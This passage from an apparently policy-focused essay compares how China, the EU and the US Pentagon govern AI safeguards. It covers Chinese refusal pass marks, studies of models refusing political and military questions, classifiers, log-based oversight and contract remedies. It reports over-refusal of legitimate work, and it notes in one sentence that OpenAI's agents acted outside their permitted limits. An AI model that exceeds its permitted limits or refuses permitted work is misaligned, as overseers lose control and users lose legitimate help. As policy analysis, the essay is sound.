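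In China, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, this covers any ordinary chatbot. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the filing process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is mostly a formality. For a public-facing product, it then submits a safety self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and gives provincial regulators accounts to test the model. If the regulators dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and they test it again, sometimes through several rounds.

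"Filing" sounds like a notification, and the older rules for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Scholars disagree about whether the new system is a form of licensing. Angela Zhang emphasises that many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence in Bit Wise supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, although the lawyers contradicted each other on some details and said the procedure kept changing.

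One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. As a result, a company may never receive a formal refusal it could challenge. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many services are held up or why.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026, the total had risen to 1,245 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, November 2026). Another 955 applications had used a simpler local registration for products that call a model someone else has already filed. An application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so the regulator can trace a bad answer back to a model.

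The regulator's power continues after launch. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the content. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must act against the user, keep the records and report the incident. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a problem or if the case is serious. The CAC can also have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules.

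### The standard's risk list and pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, turns these broad duties into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but it is meant to support filing, so a company that wants its chatbot approved has a strong reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

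| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
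| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Providers test their models with three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must contain none of the listed risks. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of these two banks, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those from the second bank and no more than 5% of those from the third. With samples of 300, a model can make 15 errors on each and still pass.

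The 90% requirement is in the body of the standard, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others.

The ceiling on wrong refusals is unusual and, in principle, a good idea. Security teams complained in 2026 that leading American models refused too much of their legitimate work, and no American rule limits how often a public chatbot may wrongly refuse. In China, however, the permitted questions must include some on the country's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't meet the standard by making its chatbot refuse everything about politics. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the forbidden list,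 which gives the state influence over its answers as well as its refusals.

The standard also covers safeguards outside the model. Providers should keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week. They must check what users type and announce that they will suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal material. Other rules are meant to preserve technical control over models that run on a user's phone, where a provider would ordinarily lose much of it. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the provider must send new security rules and keyword lists when the phone connects to the internet. The phone must also keep safety logs that it can upload or export. A user could presumably avoid the updates by keeping the phone offline.

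The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, topics in Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the American models 0% to 3%, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a research institute on Asia. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers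 tended to be shorter and less accurate.

A difference between countries could have other causes, such as the text that each company trains on. Pan and Xu found that the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. However, they wrote the questions in June 2023, and several of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now very old. Although the figures are good evidence that the pattern existed, they don't reliably indicate how often current Chinese models refuse.

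A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), investigated what triggers the refusals by testing ten models on requests that differed in only one feature. One experiment set the same political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. A model that avoided political topics in general would have refused all three versions about equally often.

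In another experiment, the researchers varied whether a request supported or opposed the government and whether it would help people act together. The second factor mattered more. Chinese models often refused to help mobilise people even for peaceful activity in support of the government. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring crowds together. The filing rules also single out services with a capacity for "social mobilization".

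Unlike the censors, the models also refused some criticism that had little to do with organising anyone, even though they could tell the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers make models refuse too much because they expect more trouble for a prohibited answer than for an unnecessary refusal. The 5% ceiling ought to discourage this, but companies submit their own test questions with their filings. A company can fill the bank of permitted questions with safe ones about geography and customs, and could then pass even if its model refused nearly all criticism of officials.

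Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals. Chinese and American models differ in their training data and their developers' choices as well as in the laws that apply to them, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have separated these effects. Still, Chinese law requires companies to block certain political content, and regulators test for it before launch, so it would be surprising if regulation had no effect.

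Models from outside China also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a comparison of answers about political figures, found that every model it tested refused at times. Russia's YandexGPT, France's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen were among those that refused more often. Some refusals only meant that the model did not recognise the person. But models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere.

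Chinese rules can affect people outside China through open-weight models, because refusals trained into a model remain when someone else runs it. Liu and colleagues found the difference between Chinese and foreign settings even among open-weight models. A European university that runs a Chinese open-weight model may therefore inherit refusals that Chinese regulators encouraged, even though Chinese officials have no power over the university. If someone there notices the refusals, the university can train the model further to remove them.

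### How the AI Act leaves safeguards to developers

The AI Act contains no comparable list of questions that a general-purpose model must refuse. If a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, its developer must test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of harms that these developers must address covers cyberattacks, "harmful manipulation", loss of control over a model, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The developer decides which combination of trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring and access rules to use against these harms.

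From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Here the EU legislature, much like China's, has decided what AI must not produce, leaving developers to choose only how to prevent it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, details how developers can meet their obligations on systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets those obligations. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires two main documents, one of which is a framework that explains how the developer will identify risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that level.

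The second document is a report on each model, which the developer normally submits to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes the results of evaluations, the safeguards the developer has chosen and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. It also describes how the developer intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse, whereas in China the list of such topics originates with the state.

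The Code gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, screening prompts and answers, training a model to refuse and restricting access to vetted users, but it does not require any of them for every model. It does require developers to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves their model within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

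Leaving the design to developers lets them change a classifier as soon as they discover a new jailbreak, without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. The weakness of the EU's approach is that developers also propose the level of risk they consider acceptable, whereas Chinese companies have a set pass mark to aim for. A developer in a hurry can write a persuasive report about safeguards that do not work well, so the Commission needs people who can recognize such reports.

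### What the Commission can do, and what it has used

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents and information from the developer. If the reply doesn't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including source code.

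The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) summarises these powers well in its headline, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. This is the main practical difference from the Chinese filing system. Europeans may therefore use a model with poor safeguards for some time before the Commission finds out.

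Fines may matter less than the power to stop a model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam. He expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks having to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. The suspension of Fable supports his view, since it led to changes in Anthropic's safeguards without any fine.

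So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler, who represents developers and saw the process directly, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use. The Commission has not named the recipients but has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

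In September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again acted outside their permitted limits, the Commission became more outspoken. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that "in extreme cases and where necessary" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models, so that it need not rely on what developers tell it. By early December, however, it did not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of a model, an order to change a safeguard, a market restriction or a fine under these rules. Nobody knows how much evidence the Commission would want before removing a popular model from the market.

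### Military and national security uses

The AI Act would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, even if both had been European, because it does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments were unwilling to give the Commission a say over their armies and intelligence services.

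Suppose the analyst with two hundred names works for a European intelligence agency. If the agency uses a system built only for national security, the AI Act does not limit what she may ask it, and the Commission cannot require the developer to make it refuse her requests. National surveillance law and human rights law still apply. If the police later used the same system in ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

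The exclusion applies only to systems, so a developer that also sells the underlying model to the public must still meet its obligations for that model. Some safeguards may therefore reach the agency indirectly, because the developer built them for everyone. They would probably not reach an agency that uses a special version with fewer refusals, like Claude Gov.

The Chinese measures have a similar gap because they cover only services for the public, which leaves out a security ministry running a model for its own staff. China's standard lists invasion of privacy as a risk, so a public chatbot should presumably refuse to profile two hundred private citizens, but the ministry's own model would not have to. In both China and the EU, the state regulates companies' public AI services far more closely than its own security services' use of AI.

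### Protection or censorship

| Power | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Set safeguards | State lists forbidden content and recommends pass marks; company builds the safeguards | Developer, within a legal duty to reduce systemic risk; a few outright bans |
| Change them | Company; regulator can demand more training before and after launch | Developer; Commission can require changes if it finds a serious risk |
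| Observe use | Company, which must report illegal use; regulator can inspect | Developer; Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
| Switch off | Regulator can withhold filing, suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Both China and the EU can inspect a model, demand changes and take it off the market. How they use these powers depends heavily on what the law tells companies to prevent. Requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a bank of 500 forbidden questions would be a sensible safeguard if the questions were all about making nerve agents, but censorship if they were about a massacre that the government wants people to forget. Engineers would do much the same work to prepare a model for either test.

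China's standard combines public protection with political censorship, sometimes in the same group of risks. For example, it lists promoting terrorism next to harming the national image. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard, explains that "safety" there includes both protecting people from physical harm and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The filing system that helps a Chinese parent keep a chatbot from showing violent material to a child also stops the chatbot from discussing a protest. The standard is therefore more than censorship, but its useful parts do not justify the political ones, and a government could easily keep the protections without the censorship.

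European law can also be misused. "Harmful manipulation" is a reasonable concern when models can persuade people effectively, but the term is vague. A future Commission might decide that models should refuse to write persuasive messages against its migration policy, and describe this as reducing a systemic risk. It would have to defend that claim if the developer asked the EU's courts to annul the decision, and it is bound by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects free expression. The courts can also cancel or reduce a fine.

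Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies too, but courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which has the greatest interest in the political restrictions. A company would also need a decision to challenge, and the agency may never issue one during the filing process. Most companies in that position will retrain the model instead.

The right to go to court protects developers better than it protects users. If the Commission privately asked a developer to have its model refuse a few more kinds of request, the developer might agree to avoid an investigation, just as Anthropic blocked some harmless coding requests to bring Fable back. Users whose requests were then refused would have no decision to appeal and might not know about the Commission's request. The EU's public complaints tool would not help them much, since it excludes the obligations on general-purpose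 models, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on those models have their own complaints channel, and employees can report problems anonymously.

On paper, Chinese users have a broader right, since the Interim Measures let anyone complain about a service that breaks the rules. But for political content, that right mostly helps users who want more restrictions. A user can report a chatbot for criticising the government, but has no obvious rule to cite if it refuses to do so.

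Other people may notice when a platform deletes a post, but usually only the person who made a request sees a model refuse it. Under the EU's Code, developers give the AI Office a list of what they intend their models to refuse, but they have to publish a summary of their reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the Commission published any changes to safeguards that it had requested, leaving out details that would help an attacker, journalists and researchers could check whether it was trying to stop models from helping with weapons or to avoid embarrassment.

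## Contracts and technical control compared

In the disputes so far, vendors stopped a customer from using their product only where they ran the service themselves. Anthropic had a written prohibition covering the use of Claude Gov but no way to act on a breach.

| Case | Deployment | Who sets and changes safeguards | Who observes use | Who can switch off | What happened in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
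| Claude Gov | Closed Pentagon networks | Anthropic through training; both sides by contract | Pentagon and its contractors | Pentagon and its contractors | Pentagon excluded Anthropic; two courts disagreed about the designations |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Cloud, on classified networks | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI, to an unknown extent | OpenAI, by its own account | No blocked request is public; OpenAI got a stricter surveillance clause |
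| Google and the Pentagon, as reported | Classified networks | Google, which adjusts filters on request | Not public | Not public | None known |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, through its standard terms | Customer; Microsoft sees only business records | Microsoft | Microsoft disabled some services; the unit reportedly moved its data |
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX's satellite network | SpaceX; later the Pentagon for some dishes | SpaceX sees location, not purpose | SpaceX | SpaceX refused coverage near Crimea; the Pentagon bought some control |
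| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's servers and partner clouds | Anthropic | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Anthropic; US government by order | Anthropic suspended the model, then added a classifier |
| Public chatbots in China | Company's servers | State lists forbidden content; company builds safeguards | Company; regulator can inspect | Company; regulator | Company usually retrains the model |
| Powerful models in the EU | Any | Developer | Developer; Commission can demand information | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw | Only requests for information so far |

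### How the two compare

If a Pentagon analyst profiles two hundred Americans in breach of a contract, the developer has to find out from an employee, an auditor or a newspaper. A classifier can flag the request as it arrives, but the flag only helps if it reaches someone willing to act on it. Anthropic never receives the risk scores from Claude Gov.

A classifier can block a request within seconds, while a contract dispute can take months or years. During a dispute, the customer can stop using a model much faster than the vendor can get a court ruling. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of President Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Anthropic waited a month for a preliminary injunction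 and six months for a final judgment.

Contracts can be more precise than technical controls, at least in their wording. A clause can forbid tracking Americans, or firing a weapon without human approval, even though a prompt may not show whether the person being tracked is American or whether a human has approved the shot. But people can disagree about what a clause means. The D.C. Circuit mentions a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered an overseas military operation, and it said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. If this was the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about, Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

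Contracts and technical controls fail in different ways. If a developer misreads a contract and accuses the government of breaching it, the government's lawyers can respond. A badly designed classifier makes the same mistake on every similar request, perhaps when the user has no time to appeal. But a classifier that works prevents the prohibited use, while a developer that proves a breach of contract usually gets money or the right to end the agreement.

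### Why promises by the US government are hard to enforce

If a developer learned from a newspaper that the Pentagon had broken its promise not to track Americans, it would want a court to order the department to stop. According to *Specific Performance*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's civil litigation manual, the United States can obtain an order that makes the other party carry out a contract, but the other party can't obtain one against the United States. The manual traces this rule to an 1889 Supreme Court decision and adds that courts have also refused injunctions where the government had not waived its immunity from lawsuits.

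Sovereign immunity bars most claims against the United States, but the Tucker Act allows some (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). Contract claims for money generally go to the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic could get an injunction in California because it sued over free speech, due process and the limits of a statute. A developer that sued only for breach of contract would be in a weaker position to get one.

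Money is also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. Most of the harm fell on the people the analyst profiled, who are not parties to the contract. The developer may have been paid on time, so it would struggle to show a financial loss beyond some damage to its reputation. The contract could set a sum for each violation in advance, but the government would have little reason to agree, and taxpayers would pay rather than the officials responsible.

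The developer may also have to keep supplying the model during a dispute. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a contractor typically keeps doing the work and seeks relief later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act doesn't apply to Other Transaction Agreements, the kind of deal the Pentagon favours for AI. Under these agreements, the parties can write their own dispute procedure, so a developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a fast one. If they don't write one, the developer may have no clear procedure to follow.

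A developer's position is even weaker if another company supplies its model to the government. Claude also reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the defence software company Palantir. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon may not fully govern how Claude is used there, because the terms between Palantir and Anthropic matter too.

Developers start from a more favourable position when an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, according to Tillipman in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Federal rules then make the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, the default. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and may charge for them. GSA's new clause overrides conflicting vendor terms where it applies, so this default protects developers less than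 it did.

The government can also end the contract, so a restriction in it lasts only as long as the agency wants the product. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026) lets an agency end a commercial contract "for the convenience of the Government", without showing that the vendor did anything wrong. The agency has to pay the vendor, generally for work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping rather than for expected future profits.

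Even when the government obstructs a contract, it may not be liable. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it owes no damages if the obstruction came from a "public and general" act that it took as a government rather than as a party to the contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court denied damages to a man who had bought silk from the government and lost a profitable resale because the government's railroad agency banned silk shipments. The Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes* (2012) explains that the doctrine is meant to leave the government no worse off than a private company would be if a new law got in the way of its contract.

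Military orders can qualify as sovereign acts. The Federal Circuit's *Conner Bros Construction v Army* (2008) describes how a contract appeals board treated an order excluding a construction company as one, because the order came from the government's war powers and only incidentally affected the contract. A general emergency order about intelligence gathering might likewise excuse the government for breaking a promise about surveillance.

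But the government can't use the doctrine to defend an act aimed specifically at cancelling contractual rights, according to Lieberman, a government contracts consultant. The doctrine is therefore unlikely to cover an order to ignore Anthropic's two prohibitions. Secretary Hegseth's January memorandum is a harder case, because it applies to every AI vendor but its purpose is to remove contractual restrictions. That purpose should probably count against the government if it relied on the memorandum to excuse a breach.

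Under a related rule, an agency cannot contract away Congress's power to regulate unless Congress has unmistakably allowed it to. This affects OpenAI's claim that its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance laws. The Pentagon could still keep that promise if Congress merely permitted more surveillance, but a law ordering the surveillance would probably override the promise.

Finally, the evidence needed to settle a contract dispute may be secret. *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) concerned the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy. After the contractors fell behind in developing it, the government terminated their $4.8 billion contract and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors blamed the government for withholding relevant knowledge, but the courts could not judge that defence because it involved state secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the right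 remedy was to leave both sides where they had been on the day the contractors sued.

A developer suing over a classified surveillance programme would need to prove what the programme did. If the government successfully claimed that the evidence was a state secret, a court might well refuse to grant either side a remedy. The Pentagon would still have a working model if it ran on a closed network, but if the developer ran the safeguards, its block might stay in place.

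### What a promise still achieves

A written prohibition can change a programme before it starts. A lawyer who reviews the plan may notice that the model's licence forbids tracking Americans and ask whether the programme would do so. If it would, the commander has to change the plan, use another model or ask for an exception. None of this requires a lawsuit. A classifier can't prompt that conversation until someone sends the model a request.

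The contract also gives inspectors and congressional committees a standard for judging the agency's conduct. That standard is most useful where the law is vague or out of date, since an official can defend a doubtful reading of a statute more easily than a clear breach of a clause the agency agreed to.

A breach may also give the developer grounds to stop supplying the military. Without such grounds, a company that stopped might itself be in breach. But Tillipman points out that leaving withdraws the whole technology, and only after the prohibited use has happened. She also cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so much that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available. Anthropic couldn't take back the copies already on the Pentagon's systems, so leaving would mostly mean withholding future versions.

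Leaving a government contract has become riskier since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Four industry groups warned in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth it. Some companies will stay away, but others will probably accept whatever terms the government offers, and those contracts won't protect anyone.

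### What happens when misuse is rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when very few requests are prohibited. Suppose, for illustration, that a government sends a model a million requests a day and ten of them are prohibited. A classifier that catches 95% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful ones would flag about 1,000 lawful requests a day and at most ten prohibited ones.

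| Requests per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Lawful | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The classifier flags about 1,010 requests, of which 9.5 are prohibited on average, so about 0.94% of its flags are correct.

Even if the classifier caught all ten prohibited requests, still only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand for about half the flags to be correct.

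If the classifier blocks every request it flags, about a thousand lawful requests out of a million fail each day. These failures won't be spread evenly. A bomb disposal unit might have requests blocked every morning, while a payroll office may never notice the classifier. If people review the flagged requests instead, at five minutes each, the work takes about 84 hours a day, which requires ten or eleven full-time reviewers with security clearances.

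A second check can reduce the work considerably. Suppose it also catches 95% of the prohibited requests it sees and wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful ones. It would leave about nine prohibited requests and ten lawful ones for human review, which one person could handle in a morning. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the word "explosive", the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

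Counting flags per account also helps. If an analyst sends two hundred prohibited requests, the classifier should flag about 190 of them. An analyst who sends two hundred lawful requests a day should get a flag only about one day in five. Anyone who could see the totals would notice the first account, unless the analyst spread the requests across several accounts.

### When lawful and unlawful requests look the same

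The account check works only if the classifier can recognise a prohibited request, and with surveillance it often can't. Two officers might upload tables of phone locations and ask the model where each phone is at night and which phones are in the same place at the same time. One officer has a court order covering the phones, while the other wants to know who has been attending protests. If the tables contain only numbers and coordinates, the two requests may be almost identical.

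A classifier that flagged 95% of the unlawful requests would also flag about 95% of the lawful ones that looked the same. If officers made a thousand such lawful requests a day, it would flag about 950 of them, rather than the one expected from the 0.1% false alarm rate.

The system could require each officer to enter the number of a court order or other approval, but it would have to check the number against a register because a dishonest officer could make one up. The agency would run that register and decide what counted as an approval. The check could therefore catch an officer acting alone, but it would do little against an agency that had approved an unlawful programme.

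Technical control works better when a request is hardly ever legitimate. The D.C. Circuit notes that Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A classifier can block complete instructions for a nerve agent without identifying the requester, because almost nobody should get them. When a request's legitimacy depends on a warrant or a person's nationality, a contract can at least state the relevant condition, and someone with access to the facts can check it.

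### How often models refuse military questions

Models designed for the public may often raise false alarms in military work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions, and the results varied greatly. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions to represent realistic, common requests that a model might classify as unsafe.

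| Model | Answered | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

"Other" includes vague answers, missing knowledge and blank responses. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank responses to 12.8% of the questions, and FitzGerald and colleagues think a filter outside the model probably caused them.

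The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the 95% figure for GPT-5.2 doesn't measure how often it would refuse a soldier's ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. They keep the veterans' questions private, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Developers have since replaced several of the models in the table, and none of the public models was a version made for classified work.

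A second study, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found very few refusals. One question was when an attack may go ahead if it will probably kill civilians. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of the questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent".

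The two studies differ mainly in their questions. Johns and colleagues removed violent content from theirs and offered three answers to choose from, so a model only had to identify the correct rule. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, which could include formatting mistakes, and many of their models were small or old. Together, the results suggest that models will usually explain the rules of war but often refuse practical questions about fighting a war. The Pentagon could find out how much this matters by counting refusals in a random sample of its staff's real requests, including routine ones.

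### Open-weight models run by governments

A government that dislikes a developer's refusals can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and a company can adapt the model for military use. EdgeRunner, for example, started with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions. Additional military training barely reduced the refusals, to 96.7% in EdgeRunner's first military version. A further modified version refused 29.0%.

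Open weights weaken contractual control as well. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has no account to close and no logs to search for violations. If it ends the licence, the government still has the model. The developer could sue, but it would face the same obstacles as any other supplier and have even less evidence of what had happened.

The option of using an open model also affects developers that never release their weights. If an open model can do the analyst's job well enough, a developer has much less leverage when it threatens to withhold the next version of a closed one. How much less depends on the task, since a government that switched would give up any advantage the closed model has and have to do its own hosting, testing and repairs.

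A government that runs its own model could still build good safeguards around it, though no outside company could require it to. In some respects these safeguards could be better than a commercial vendor's, because the government has access to warrants, case files and the identities of its staff.

### Combining contracts and technical control

OpenAI's arrangement shows why technical control needs contractual backing. Tillipman quotes Altman as telling employees he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI for its superior models "even if our safety stack annoys them". If so, the safeguards depend on the government's willingness to tolerate them, and a contract clause specifying who may change them would protect them better.

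Where a developer can't see how the government uses its model, as on Claude Gov, a third party could hold the logs. On a classified network, the third party could be a team with security clearances that answers to neither the developer nor the commander using the model. The system would record each request, the answer, any flag and what happened next, in a form that neither side could alter unnoticed. The developer could learn how many flags concerned surveillance of Americans without seeing any prompts. If the team found a breach, it could certify this to both sides, which would give the developer grounds to withdraw without having to prove secret facts in court.

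If ten requests in a million are prohibited, a random sample of a thousand has about a 1% chance of including one. The team should therefore start by reviewing flagged accounts and unusual patterns, and use random samples to measure how often the model refuses lawful work. Even a complete log would not show what users did with the answers, so the team would sometimes need to interview them.

The contract could also require both sides to agree on changes to the safeguards. If every change needed prior agreement, a new jailbreak might spread while lawyers negotiated, so the developer could be allowed to tighten a classifier immediately. The change would expire after a week unless the government accepted it. Loosening a classifier would normally need both sides' agreement. In an emergency, a commander could override a block, and the system would send a record to the team holding the logs. This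 would address much of the Pentagon's objection to having to call a company during an operation, while leaving evidence if commanders abused the exception.

An agreed list of refusals might also protect the developer. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's concern that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which might make a defence system "fail to engage". Even an agreed refusal could technically fall under the court's reading of "manipulate". But the Pentagon would find it much harder to call the refusal a security threat after approving it in writing.

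OpenAI said in its March update that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of AI developers, cloud providers, and Pentagon policy and operational staff. That group could write a standard procedure for changing safeguards so that each vendor doesn't have to negotiate its own.

Finally, both sides could test every new version before it replaces the old one. The Pentagon already tests new Claude models. A joint test could include lawful requests that the model must answer and prohibited requests that it must refuse. The government would keep some requests secret so that the developer couldn't train the model to pass. The old version would stay available in case the new one failed in use.

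A larger test can rule out lower rates of wrongful refusal. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen lawful requests without a wrongful refusal, the testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate on similar requests is below 1%. If it does the same on 3,000 requests, the limit falls to 0.1%. A model that receives a million such requests a day could still wrongly refuse up to about a thousand of them.

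## The arguments for developer, government and independent control

A contract can require both sides to agree before anyone changes a safeguard, but one of them still has to prevail when they disagree. The Pentagon and its supporters think the officials who answer to voters should prevail. Anthropic wants developers to be able to keep a few firm limits, and civil liberties groups support it largely because they think existing law protects people poorly. Others want Congress to set the limits, or outsiders to check both the company and the government.

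### Government control

The argument for government control has these premises:

- Decisions about the use of force belong to people whom voters can remove.
- A company's executives answer to its owners, so when they forbid a lawful military use they make such a decision without answering to voters.
- Commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do, and a vendor's conditions make that harder.

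If all of this is right, the government should decide which lawful uses a model allows. Secretary Hegseth took this position in a January 2026 speech, saying his department would accept only models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" (transcribed by Hendrix, 2026, in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

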